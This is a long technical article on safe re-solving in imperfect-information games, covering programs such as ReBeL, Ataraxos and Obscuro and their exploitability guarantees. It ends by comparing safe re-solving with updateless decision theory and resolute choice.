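Unsafe re-solving can be exploited partly because it gives the same reply every time. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Rock-Paper-Scissors+, this time with the opponent moving first, in secret. In equilibrium the opponent picks rock and paper 40% of the time each, but suppose the agent's solver computes 40.01% for rock and 39.99% for paper. Always playing paper is then a best reply, but an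 opponent who knows this can pick scissors and win 2 points every time, since scissors counts double.

Their program, ReBeL, varies its reply from game to game. It relies on a property of self-play solvers such as counterfactual regret minimisation. These solvers revise both players' strategies over many iterations, and only the average of those strategies approaches an equilibrium. An agent that picks one iteration at random and follows its strategy throughout will, in expectation, play exactly that average. ReBeL therefore works as follows:

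1. It starts from a range for each player and runs *T* iterations on the next part of the game. A neural network estimates the values beyond that part, as in DeepStack.
2. It picks one of the iterations at random.
3. It plays its own strategy from that iteration and assumes that the opponent is following theirs from the same iteration.
4. When play leaves the part it has searched, it updates both ranges on that assumption and starts again.

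Coin Toss shows why the random replies balance out. Suppose the solver is working on the opponent's choice between selling and playing, and a perfect network supplies the values after "play". Those are the values when the agent guesses the more likely side.

If the opponent's current strategy plays more Heads coins than Tails coins, the agent guesses Heads. Playing a Tails coin is then worth $1.50 more than selling it, so the solver shifts the opponent's strategy towards Tails coins until it plays more of them than Heads coins. The agent now guesses Tails, playing a Tails coin becomes worth $0.50 less than selling it, and the strategy shifts back towards Heads coins. These effects cancel only if the agent guesses Tails in three times as many iterations as Heads. An agent that picks an iteration at random therefore guesses Heads a quarter of the time, which is optimal.

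This works only if the opponent doesn't know which iteration the agent has drawn. An opponent who did know could win $0.75 when the draw led to "always Heads" and $0.25 when it led to "always Tails", or $0.375 on average. Without that knowledge, the opponent can't average more than zero. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the opponent may know the whole algorithm but not the results of its random draws. The agent also needs a new draw in every game, because an opponent could work out a fixed choice by watching the agent play.

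Suppose the network's estimates are off by at most *δ*. Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL's expected play is then within

*C*₁·*δ* + *C*₂/√*T*

of an equilibrium, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the game. (The printed theorem also multiplies the second term by *δ*. That would make play perfect after any number of iterations whenever the network was exact, and the proof supports only the version above.) The proof works backwards from the end of the game. In the last part the agent needs no network, so a random iteration gives an approximate equilibrium. Each earlier part then adds a limited error of its own, and a game has a fixed number of parts.

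The guarantee holds in expectation, so in a single game the agent may draw an early iteration with a very poor strategy. ReBeL makes this less likely by drawing later iterations more often, matching a solver that gives them more weight.

### How ReBeL performed

Brown and colleagues avoided a gadget game because they thought its constraints made programs play worse, and because it can produce ranges that were absent from the network's training. ReBeL trains its network through self-play, using the same search that it later uses in matches. In a test on the last two betting rounds of hold'em, this training reduced exploitability to the level that the standard solver reaches after about 125 iterations on the full game. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful.

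The most direct test of the random draws used small versions of Liar's dice. Brown and colleagues averaged the strategies from 1,024 runs of ReBeL. The averaged strategy's exploitability was between 0.015 and 0.024 in three of the versions, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for the standard solver on the whole game. ReBeL's true exploitability may be lower, because averaging 1,024 runs only approximates its expected play.

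In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had lost the least of the four professionals who played Libratus. It won 165 mbb/h over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69 after adjusting for luck. It also won 881 mbb/h against local best response, though in that test local best response had to call throughout the first two betting rounds.

The theorem doesn't cover the program that achieved these poker results. In the proven version, the solver uses the network to evaluate the current iteration's strategies, which can change abruptly even late in a run. For poker, Brown and colleagues used the network to evaluate the average strategies so far, which settle down, and then recovered the current iteration's values with a shortcut. They leave open whether the shortcut is sound, since it is exact only if play beyond the searched part of the game stays the same from one iteration to the next.

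The unproven version was stronger. It beat Baby Tartanian8, a champion program from 2016, by 9 ± 4 mbb/h, while the version with the proof, trained in the same way, lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 mbb/h.

### Treating search as one more training step

ReBeL has to track every hand that either player might hold. This is feasible with the 1,326 hands of hold'em, but not in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the agent improve its strategy at the current decision by as much as one more step of training would, instead of solving a subgame.

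They call a search method and a learning algorithm update equivalent if, from any starting strategy, the search plays each action with the probability that the learning algorithm would give it after one more step. To build such a search, the agent does the following:

1. It samples histories that fit what it has observed, assuming that both players have followed the blueprint.
2. It tries each available action from each history and plays the game out with the blueprint.
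3. It averages the results to get a value *Q*(*a*) for each action *a*.
4. It applies the learning algorithm's update to its strategy at this decision and samples an action.

The choice of update determines how far the strategy moves. If the update simply picks the action with the highest value, the agent plays a best reply to its beliefs, which is as exploitable as ordinary unsafe re-solving. Sokota and colleagues use a gentler update called mirror descent. It replaces the blueprint's probability *π*(*a*) with a new one proportional to

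*π*(*a*) · exp(*s* · *Q*(*a*)),

where *s* is the step size. This is the strategy with the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty for leaving the blueprint. The penalty is 1/*s* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

In the almost perfect blueprint for Coin Toss, the opponent plays 51% of its Heads coins and 50% of its Tails coins. Under the beliefs this implies, guessing Heads wins about one cent on average and guessing Tails loses about one cent. This difference is so small that a limited step barely changes the strategy.

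| Step size | Agent's chance of guessing Heads | Best-responding opponent's average (cents per game) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blueprint) | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 25.4% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 28.9% | 3.9 |
| 50 | 47.3% | 22.3 |
| No limit (unsafe re-solving) | 100% | 75 |

A small step can still go in the wrong direction. With Brown and Sandholm's poor blueprint, where the agent gives Heads a probability of 0.6, a step of size 1 cuts the chance of forfeiting from 25% to 10%. But it also makes the agent guess Tails less often, and exploitability rises from $0.50 to $0.52.

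Sokota and colleagues prove that mirror descent does no worse than the blueprint in cooperative games, where all players receive the same payoff, if the step is small enough and the blueprint gives every action positive probability. They have no such proof for games with an opponent, where repeated steps can cycle or diverge, even in rock-paper-scissors. They therefore add a second penalty, for moving away from a fixed reference strategy, which dampened the cycles in their experiments.

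In tests on Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's moves, this version started from a blueprint that moves at random. The search cut exploitability from 74 to 50 in one game and from 78 to 50 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. These figures were measured by training an attacker against the search, so a better attacker might win more. The random blueprint was a very weak starting point, and long training without any search brought exploitability down to 20 and 15.

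The effect of step size is clearer in the cooperative card game Hanabi. As Sokota and colleagues increased it, the agent's score rose and then fell. Small steps missed improvements, while large ones took the players too far from the strategies their beliefs were based on.

### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which uses this kind of search and was the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. One network chooses moves and predicts the result, and another guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move in its main match, Ataraxos sampled possible boards, played 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves, and averaged the predicted results for each candidate move. It then updated its strategy once using both penalties, one pulling it towards its own network's choices and the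 other towards random moves. This took about 1.3 seconds.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had time and reason to look for weaknesses, since he had three weeks, knew the program wouldn't adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

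Most of this strength comes from the trained network. The team used Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means scoring about 64%, to measure how much the search and each penalty contribute.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the penalty towards random moves | 2174 |
| Search with a crude guess at the hidden pieces | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty towards its own network | 1733 |

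Without the penalty that keeps its search close to its own network, Ataraxos would play much worse with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the network that real opponents don't share. Unsafe re-solving has the same fault.

In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, Niemeijer played 50 games against the network alone and later 50 against the network with search. The network alone won 26 and lost 21. With search, it won 31 and lost 14, even though Niemeijer had by then become familiar with the program's style. The difference could be partly luck.

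Nobody has measured the exploitability of Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues point out that a search that imitates a single step can improve play only by a limited amount, however much computing time it has.

### A penalty that holds after many steps

In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues showed that an agent can take many steps and still have a limit on the damage, provided that the reference strategy stays fixed. Each player maximises

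expected payoff − *η* · KL(new strategy, reference strategy),

where *η* is the weight of the penalty. Let *ε* be the total that the two players could gain by switching from their reference strategies to best responses, and let ‖*R*‖ be the largest payoff in the game. If the players solve the whole game with this penalty, the exploitability of the resulting strategies is at most

*ε* + ‖*R*‖ · √(4*ε*/*η*).

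The proof has three steps:

1. In the solution, neither player wants to return to the reference strategy, although returning would save the penalty. The payoffs gained by leaving must therefore cover the penalties. Those gains can't add up to more than *ε*, so the two divergences together are at most *ε*/*η*.
2. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts each divergence *D* into a limit on how far the probabilities have moved. Their total change is at most √(2*D*).
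3. If a strategy's probabilities change by a total of *d*, expected payoffs change by at most ‖*R*‖ · *d*. Adding the changes for both players gives the second term of the bound.

If the reference strategies are an exact equilibrium, *ε* is zero and the solution can't differ from them. The penalty therefore breaks the ties that remain even when beliefs are correct. When every reply has the same expected payoff, as in rock-paper-scissors, only the reference strategy avoids a penalty.

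Away from an exact equilibrium, the bound quickly becomes loose. With *ε* = 0.01, *η* = 0.1 and ‖*R*‖ = 1, it is

0.01 + √(0.04/0.1) ≈ 0.64.

This allows exploitability to grow to 64 times its original value. At *η* = 0.2, the weight used in the experiments, the limit is still 0.46. Guaranteeing that exploitability at most doubles would require *η* = 400, and the agent would then hardly change its strategy. The proof also covers only strategies represented as plans for the whole game, whereas the networks in the experiments choose probabilities separately at each decision.

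### Why the bound can fail in a subgame

If the agent applies the penalty only in a subgame, with fixed beliefs about how play got there, the theorem bounds exploitability only within that subgame. The opponent can still change their earlier moves, so exploitability in the whole game can exceed the bound.

Suppose that in Coin Toss the blueprint opponent plays 1% of its Heads coins and sells everything else, while the agent guesses Heads a quarter of the time. The opponent can't gain by changing strategy, and the agent can gain only 0.75 cents a game, so *ε* is 0.0075. With *η* = 0.1 and ‖*R*‖ = 1, the bound for the whole game is about 0.56.

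If the agent re-solves only after "play", the agent is certain that the coin is Heads. Always guessing Heads now gains $1.50 over the blueprint and the penalty is only about $0.14, so the agent guesses Heads almost every time. An opponent who sells Heads coins and plays Tails coins can then win $0.75 a game, well above the bound.

Over the whole game, the $1.50 counted for little because the blueprint opponent reaches the subgame only once in 200 games. But it counts in full within the subgame, which the real opponent can reach far more often. Kubicek and colleagues argue that the danger is smaller in practice because a strong blueprint usually leaves little to gain in any one subgame. They accept, however, that either a penalty or a single-step update can increase exploitability in the worst case.

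### Building the gadget by sampling

Kubicek and colleagues compared these protections with an opt-out gadget that works in large games. Other programs build the gadget game in full before solving it, which is impossible if the subgame has too many histories. Theirs only samples from it, using a policy-gradient method, a kind of training that makes an action more likely when it does better than expected:

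1. A network generates a starting history, with probabilities that reflect chance and the agent's play but not the opponent's.
2. A small temporary network decides how often the opponent enters the subgame or opts out.
3. The program plays the game out from that history with the current strategies, which gives an estimate of what entering is worth.
4. It compares this with the opt-out payoff, which a trained network estimates from the blueprint, and adjusts the temporary network.
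5. It adjusts both players' strategies, scaling the change by the probability that the opponent enters.

The program repeats these steps until its time runs out. Kubicek and colleagues chose the opt-out gadget over Maxmargin because the gadget needs only a choice between two actions. In Maxmargin, the opponent chooses among all the information sets at the start of the subgame, and in a large game the program has no count of them.

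### The August 2026 experiments

The first tests used rock-paper-scissors and the version of Matching Pennies in which matching on Tails scores double. The blueprints already had exploitability below 0.02, so re-solving could improve them only slightly but could make them much worse. With a fixed reference strategy, unsafe re-solving stayed close to the equilibrium. A weaker penalty for departing from the reference let it move further towards an exploitable best reply. It also drifted towards such a reply when the reference strategy followed the current one, as in ordinary training.

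With the sampled gadget, exploitability rose at first because the temporary network starts out random and has to learn when the opponent would enter. Exploitability then settled slightly above the blueprint's level. Kubicek and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to errors in the estimated opt-out payoffs.

They next re-solved every decision in three small games: Goofspiel with five cards, Leduc hold'em, and Battleship on a 2 × 2 board with one ship. For each game they took blueprints from near the start, the middle and the end of training, and allowed 2, 5 or 10 seconds per decision. Every method improved the weak blueprints, and the gadget improved them most. Earlier experiments with exact solvers had often favoured unsafe re-solving. Kubicek and colleagues give two partial explanations for the difference. The fixed reference strategy limited the unsafe methods, and their training method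 keeps some probability on every action, which helps a gadget find better solutions.

With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, the gadget seemed to increase exploitability slightly, even with more time. This is consistent with the safety theorem, which assumes that the agent solves the gadget game and knows the correct opt-out payoffs. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that the solver had too little time to converge in the earlier subgames and that errors then built up over later ones. They also suspect noise in the estimated payoffs, the generated histories and the sampled play. They didn't test these explanations separately.

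The large games were Goofspiel with ten cards and Battleship on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 boards. Exploitability takes too much computation to measure in games this large, so each method played against a blueprint from a different training run. The blueprint's side got the same extra time per decision, 10 or 30 seconds, and used it to continue training from the start of the game. Re-solving won over 80% of Battleship games.

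All the other methods did better than the single-step update, which gained only a little in Battleship. This fits the limit the Ataraxos team described, although these networks were much smaller than Ataraxos's. Unsafe re-solving with a fixed reference strategy often beat the gadget, possibly because scaling each change by the probability of entering makes the gadget learn more slowly. In further Battleship matches against a random player and a program using strong players' tactics, the single-step update again gained least, and the differences among the other methods were inconclusive.

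## What happens when the subgame is too large to list?

Most gadget games start from a list of every history consistent with public information. In two-player hold'em, the list has at most about 1.6 million deals, which a computer can handle. In Fog of War chess, it can contain more than 10¹⁸ positions. Programs for such games have to leave out most of the list, so the usual safety proof no longer applies to them.

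Fog of War chess, or dark chess, differs from ordinary chess in two main ways. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the enemy king, often without warning.

### Why the list keeps growing

Listing only the positions the agent considers possible isn't enough, because the opponent's choices also depend on positions that only the opponent considers possible. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, illustrate this with a bluff. Their program Obscuro, playing White, captured on d6 with a bishop even though it knew that Black could recapture. But Black couldn't see White's queen. If the queen was on d1, it was guarding the bishop, and recapturing could have lost Black their own queen.

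White knew that its queen wasn't on d1. If it had considered only positions it thought possible, it would have expected Black to recapture. To find the bluff, it also had to consider positions that it could rule out but Black couldn't.

Each position added this way means adding others that one of the players could confuse with it, as in the earlier card game with four possible deals. Zhang and Sandholm call the complete list the common-knowledge set. In poker, it is the public state.

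In chess, the chain can connect positions that seem unrelated. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, each after two moves by each side, that were reached by moving almost entirely different pieces. The shortest chain between them, found by computer search, has nine links. A standard gadget game starting from either position would have to include the other.

The paper also calculates how large these sets can get. Suppose both sides push all their pawns until they block each other, then shuffle their other pieces around behind the pawns. Each side can arrange those pieces in about 2 × 10⁹ ways, so a player may face that many possible positions. The common-knowledge set includes every combination of the two sides' arrangements, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions.

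The number of possible positions rarely gets that large in real games, because both players try to gather information. In a sample of Obscuro's games, the average number from one player's point of view was 17,264. A program can store that many positions, but not the whole common-knowledge set that contains them.

### Cutting the list short

Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, proposed stopping the chain after a fixed number of links. They illustrate this with a game in which chance draws a number from 1 to 100 and tells each player only which group it belongs to:

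- the agent's groups are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and so on;
- the opponent's groups are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and so on.

Both players then pick Heads or Tails. The agent scores the number if both pick Heads, 100 minus the number if both pick Tails, and zero if their picks differ.

Suppose the number is 4. The agent knows only that it is 4 or 5, so the order-1 knowledge set is {4, 5}. An opponent who sees one of those numbers might think it is 3 or 6, so the order-2 set is {3, 4, 5, 6}. The order-3 set adds 2 and 7, which the agent couldn't tell apart from 3 and 6, respectively. The sets keep growing until they reach the common-knowledge set, which contains all 100 numbers.

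In knowledge-limited subgame solving of order *k*, the agent may change its strategy only in the order-*k* set. Zhang and Sandholm mostly use order 1. When the number is 4, the method works like this:

1. The agent looks for a new strategy for the group {4, 5}.
2. It freezes its strategy for 3 and 6 at the blueprint. These numbers still matter, because an opponent who sees {3, 4} has to make the same choice for both.
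3. It drops all the other numbers. Nothing the agent does at 4 or 5 can affect how an opponent should play with a group such as {7, 8}.

Including the frozen numbers takes almost no extra computation. If the blueprint picks Heads 90% of the time when the agent sees {2, 3}, then at 3 the agent averages 2.7 points if the opponent picks Heads and 9.7 if the opponent picks Tails. The agent can add these fixed amounts to the payoffs and search only 4 and 5.

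### How safe changes add up to an unsafe strategy

If the agent did this for just one of its information sets, the result would be safe, for the same reason as with the standard gadget. But an agent that re-solves whichever information set it reaches is in effect changing its strategy in all of them, and each change assumes that its strategy in the others stays fixed.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that this can fail badly. In their counterexample, chance draws a number from 1 to *N*, which has no effect on the payoffs, and shows it only to the agent. The players then play matching pennies, and the opponent wins if the coins match. Under the blueprint, the agent plays Heads with probability 1/2 + 2/*N* whatever the number is.

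Let *N* be 100 and the stake 1 point. The blueprint picks Heads 52% of the time, which is slightly too often. Suppose the agent draws a 7. It treats its play for the other 99 numbers as fixed, so the most it can do to correct the imbalance is always pick Tails on a 7. It reasons the same way about every other number, so it always picks Tails.

| Numbers for which the agent re-solves | Overall chance of Heads | Opponent's best average (points per game) |
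|---|---|---|
| None (blueprint) | 52% | 0.04 |
| Only 7 | 51.48% | 0.0296 |
| All 100 | 0% | 1 |

Exploitability rises to 25 times its original level, and the factor grows in proportion to *N*. This is the same mistake as spending a whole gift in every subgame, because the agent corrects one small error in full 100 times.

To see how often this happens in practice, Zhang and Sandholm ran the order-1 method at every information set in several small games. They deliberately weakened the blueprints by forcing the agent to spread a quarter of its probability evenly over all its actions. They expected this to be a hard test because it builds the same kind of error into every situation. The table shows exploitability, with payoffs scaled between −1 and 1.

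| Game | Blueprint | After re-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex, 2 × 2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, prizes in random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, prizes in increasing order | 0.17 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Liar's dice, one five-sided die each | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Number game with 100 numbers | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

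Re-solving lowered exploitability in every game except the number game, where it rose more than sevenfold. Re-solving also helped in three poker tests with blueprints that bet or folded too often, though by as little as 1%. When the blueprint was an exact equilibrium, re-solving never made it worse.

These results are encouraging, but the games may be too small to reveal the problem. In the counterexample, the damage grows with the number of situations the agent could be in that the opponent can't tell apart. The opponent has only five possible rolls to consider in this version of Liar's dice, while the number of situations can run into the thousands or millions in Fog of War chess.

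### What it takes to restore a guarantee

Zhang and Sandholm offer several repairs. One is to save each new solution for later games and play the current game with the old blueprint. In the counterexample, the agent would switch to Tails for the first three numbers it drew. For the fourth, it would keep an 8% chance of Heads, which brings the overall chance of Heads to exactly 50%, and it would make no changes after that. This is safe because each solution takes the earlier ones into account. But it doesn't help in the current game, and the agent has to store every solution.

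The agent can also re-solve only some of the time, following a random rule fixed in advance so that it never relies on two conflicting changes at once. With 100 numbers that all affect one another, it could re-solve in only 1% of games. The overall chance of Heads would then fall only from 52% to 51.48%, so the agent would be safe but would hardly improve.

Their third result needs no such restrictions, but the blueprint must already be an exact equilibrium. Order-1 re-solving at every information set then gives an affine equilibrium, a weighted combination of equilibrium strategies in which the weights add up to 1 but some can be negative. An opponent can exploit such a strategy only by leaving equilibrium play and becoming exploitable in return. If a game has only one equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors does, the agent still plays that equilibrium exactly. In a large game, however, the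 blueprint is never exact, and the counterexample shows how much a small error can grow.

In *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023) modify the order-1 re-solving method and prove that their version, Safe-1-KLSS, is safe. According to Zhang and Sandholm, it requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every strategy the opponent could play. The usual condition concerns only the opponent's best result at each information set.

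The stricter condition works because the effects of separate changes add up. If no single change makes the agent worse off against a given opponent, all of them together can't either. But the condition can also rule out useful changes. In the counterexample, picking Heads less often would do worse against an opponent who always picks Tails, and picking it more often would do worse against one who always picks Heads, so the agent would have to keep its 52%.

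Zhang and Sandholm object that this keeps the agent too close to its blueprint, especially when the blueprint is bad. They add that the method drops every position the agent knows is not the actual one, so it would miss long bluffs in chess. Limits on how far a strategy can move, such as the one Kubicek and colleagues proved, also apply to partial subgames, but they allow some increase in exploitability.

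For still larger games, Liu and colleagues also limit how the opponent can reach the subgame and how it can act there. They claim only that this opponent-limited search preserves "some safety in the limit". Both of their methods ran orders of magnitude faster than standard re-solving in medium-sized poker games. The opponent-limited version also improved play in a two-player form of Mahjong that is too large for standard re-solving.

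### Obscuro

Obscuro keeps the same positions as the order-1 method but doesn't freeze the agent's strategy in any of them. This gives the search more freedom but gives up the guarantee. Zhang and Sandholm call this method knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving, and describe it as pretending that the order-2 set is the whole common-knowledge set.

In the counterexample, the order-2 set is the whole set, so the agent would plan for all 100 numbers together. It could bring its overall chance of Heads to 50%, as long as the solver returned the same plan whichever number came up. Planning with the order-2 set can still go wrong in the game with number groups. When the number is 4, the agent plans what it would do at 3 as if 2 were impossible. But an agent that actually saw {2, 3} couldn't rule out 2, so it might play differently from the plan.

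Before each move, Obscuro does the following:

1. It updates its list of every position consistent with what it has seen.
2. It takes the relevant part of its search from the previous move. If this contains fewer than 256 of the possible positions, it adds others at random and assumes that the opponent would know the exact position in each of those.
3. It builds a gadget game, using values from the previous search as limits on what the opponent may earn.
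4. It solves this game by self-play while extending the search tree, and uses the chess program Stockfish to evaluate new positions.
5. It picks a move at random from at most three candidates if its strategy meets all the limits. Otherwise it plays the likeliest move.

Obscuro uses Maxmargin when it can meet all the limits and the opt-out gadget when it can't. Stockfish evaluates each position as if both players could see the whole board, so Obscuro also ignores the effect of beliefs on a position's value. In 2021, Zhang and Sandholm acknowledged that this had no theoretical justification, but they expected it to do little harm in chess, where a position's value depends mostly on which pieces are left.

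Their 2021 program, which used the frozen method, had lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the top-rated player on the chess.com blitz list. Obscuro scored 85.1% against that program over 1,000 games. It also won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated from 1450 to 2006. In August 2024, running on an ordinary six-core desktop computer, it beat the player then ranked first 16–4 over 20 games.

Unfreezing the strategy accounts for only part of the improvement. Obscuro scored 58% against a copy of itself that used the frozen method, and 70.2% against a copy that chose its moves with more randomness. With a crude evaluation instead of Stockfish's, it still scored 55% against the 2021 program, so better search must explain some of the gain.

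Zhang and Sandholm state that Obscuro's method has no worst-case safety guarantee, but argue that it should usually help, because a strategy left over from a shallow search is easy to improve. They also point out that safety is hard even to define here, because Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game to compare its play with. Within Obscuro's search tree, either player could typically gain about half a pawn by switching strategy, but this figure leaves out everything beyond the tree.

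Obscuro's 16–4 win over the top player is good evidence of strength. That score would be unlikely between equal players (*p* = 0.012), and the human could study the first ten games overnight before playing the rest. But as with the poker matches, the result is not strong evidence of low exploitability. The four losses also don't prove that Obscuro's strategy is flawed. Obscuro sometimes leaves its king open to capture on White's third move, and Zhang and Sandholm think this risk is probably part of optimal play.

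## Does safe re-solving amount to updateless choice?

With safe re-solving, an agent can replan partway through a game and still keep its original plan's worst-case value. Under updateless decision theory, an agent also judges whole policies in advance. The two approaches can lead to the same play, but safe re-solving guarantees only that the agent's worst case is no worse than under its existing plan. This guarantee also depends on the opponent's gain being the agent's loss.

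### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a situation in which updateful and updateless agents choose differently. Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

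By then, paying just loses $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent can't have signed a contract that forces it to pay, because it didn't know about the game. Nesov asks whether paying would be "an example of winning" and leaves the question open. One reader objected that paying can't bring the $10,000 any closer once the coin has landed. Another replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes.

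According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum LessWrong, agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, refuse Omega, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a rule under which the agent pays. Dai describes the agent as a program, S, whose input is everything it remembers and observes, and each possible world as a larger program that runs S or a prediction of S. For each possible output, the agent works out how these larger programs would run if S gave that output for its current input, then picks the output with the highest expected utility. It still considers worlds that conflict with its observations, and can ignore them only if its output makes no difference there.

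In counterfactual mugging, the output "pay" affects what happens after both heads and tails, so the agent considers both outcomes. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *r*, paying is worth 5,000*r* − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying is better whenever *r* is above 50.5%.

Dai also gives an example in which the rule reproduces ordinary updating. The agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, it states the probability of red and receives a score for accuracy. The best answer is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which matches Bayes' rule. This fits the earlier finding that updating is harmless for a lone decision maker.

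*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a version of the theory that evaluates every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input. It finds the best mapping once and afterwards only looks up its answer. In Coin Toss, this would mean comparing all values of *q*, the chance of guessing Heads, before the coin lands.

### Resolute choice

Philosophers had already discussed whether a rational person should carry out a plan that no longer looks worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains the issue with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. They are paid before they are due to drink it, and they keep the money whether or not they do.

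Someone who always picks the best action at the time won't drink the toxin. They know this at midnight, so they can't form the intention and don't get the money. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that a rational agent should follow whichever way of deliberating serves it best overall. That sometimes requires resolute choice, carrying out a plan it did well to adopt even when another action now looks better, so they conclude that the agent should drink. According to the encyclopedia, some people find this completely counter-intuitive and count it against the theory.

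A resolute agent needs an earlier plan to stick to. Nesov's agent has none, so to choose updatelessly it works out which policy would have been best. A poker program has an earlier plan, its blueprint, so re-solving is more like resolute choice than updateless choice. But McClennen's resolute agent keeps to the planned action, while a program that re-solves safely may take a different action as long as the plan's worst-case value doesn't fall.

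### The argument for calling re-solving updateless

The following argument combines ideas from the two subjects. It does not come from Dai, Nesov or the researchers who developed re-solving.

1. The right measure of a strategy is its worst-case value, judged before play begins.
2. The opt-out payoffs tell the agent what the rest of its strategy requires of the current subgame.
3. Replanning within those limits can't lower the worst-case value.
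4. An agent can therefore wait, observe, replan and still keep the value of its original plan.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the safety theorem proves the claim about replanning, provided that the limits are correct and the agent solves the gadget game exactly.

The agent in this argument replans after observing something, but it isn't updateful in the usual sense. After "play" in Coin Toss, an updateful agent guesses the likelier side. An agent with opt-out payoffs may have to mix its guesses even when its beliefs clearly favour one side, because the limits set by those payoffs protect it against choices the opponent could have made earlier. It has updated on where it is in the game but kept some information about other ways the game could have gone.

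The claim about what the opt-out payoffs record is only roughly right. In Coin Toss, the rest of the game requires only that playing a coin be worth no more to the opponent than selling it. But the opt-out payoffs record what the opponent could earn by playing against the blueprint, regardless of the selling prices. Brown and Sandholm's blueprint guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits $1, so the opt-out payoffs are $0 for Heads and $0.50 for Tails.

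Staying within these limits is enough to prevent harm, but the limits are stricter than the rest of the game makes necessary. Gifts and accurate equilibrium values reduce this excess strictness.

### Worst case or expected utility?

Updateless decision theory evaluates a policy by its expected utility under a prior, while safe re-solving evaluates it by its result against the most damaging opponent. The two can therefore lead to very different choices, even if both evaluate the policy in advance.

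Being updateless doesn't make an agent safe. Suppose an updateless agent is sure that its opponent in Coin Toss plays 3/4 of Heads coins and 1/2 of Tails coins, whatever the agent does. The best policy it can choose in advance is to guess Heads every time, as unsafe re-solving does. A best-responding opponent would win an average of $0.75 a game against this policy.

The updateless agent finds the safe answer if its model includes an opponent who responds to its policy. In Dai's terms, the opponent could be a program that examines S and computes the best reply. The agent's expected winnings are then −|*q* − 1/4|, so it guesses Heads a quarter of the time.

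With a mixture of the two models, the answer depends on their probabilities. Let *λ* be the probability that the opponent follows the fixed strategy, and 1 − *λ* the probability that they best-respond. For *q* of at least 1/4, the agent expects to win

(*q* − 1/4) × [*λ*/4 − (1 − *λ*)].

The bracket is positive when *λ* is above 80%. An agent that is 90% sure of the fixed strategy therefore guesses Heads every time and expects to win about 9 cents a game, though it could lose 75 cents. It has no reason to use safe re-solving unless it cares about the worst case for its own sake.

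A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a similar complication, in which there might also be a "No-mega" that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is *n*, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *n*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*n* dollars. An agent that maximises expected utility should pay if *n* is below about 33%, and otherwise refuse.

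An agent that wants the best worst case without assuming any value of *n* should randomise. Suppose each being's expected reward is proportional to the probability of the behaviour it rewards. Then an agent that pays Omega about 67% of the time averages about $3,311 whichever being it meets. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this is never the only best policy, whatever the value of *n*, because its expected payoff is linear in the probability of paying.

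### What the blueprint has to supply

McAllister's updateless agent looks for the best policy, whereas safe re-solving looks for a strategy that is no worse than the blueprint, so the quality of its result depends on the blueprint. In Coin Toss, the opt-out method can leave the agent's exploitability at $0.50, even though a policy with zero exploitability exists. If the blueprint in counterfactual mugging is to refuse, a method that guarantees only to match it could keep earning nothing instead of $4,950.

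The two goals coincide in a zero-sum game if the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, because no strategy then has a better worst case.

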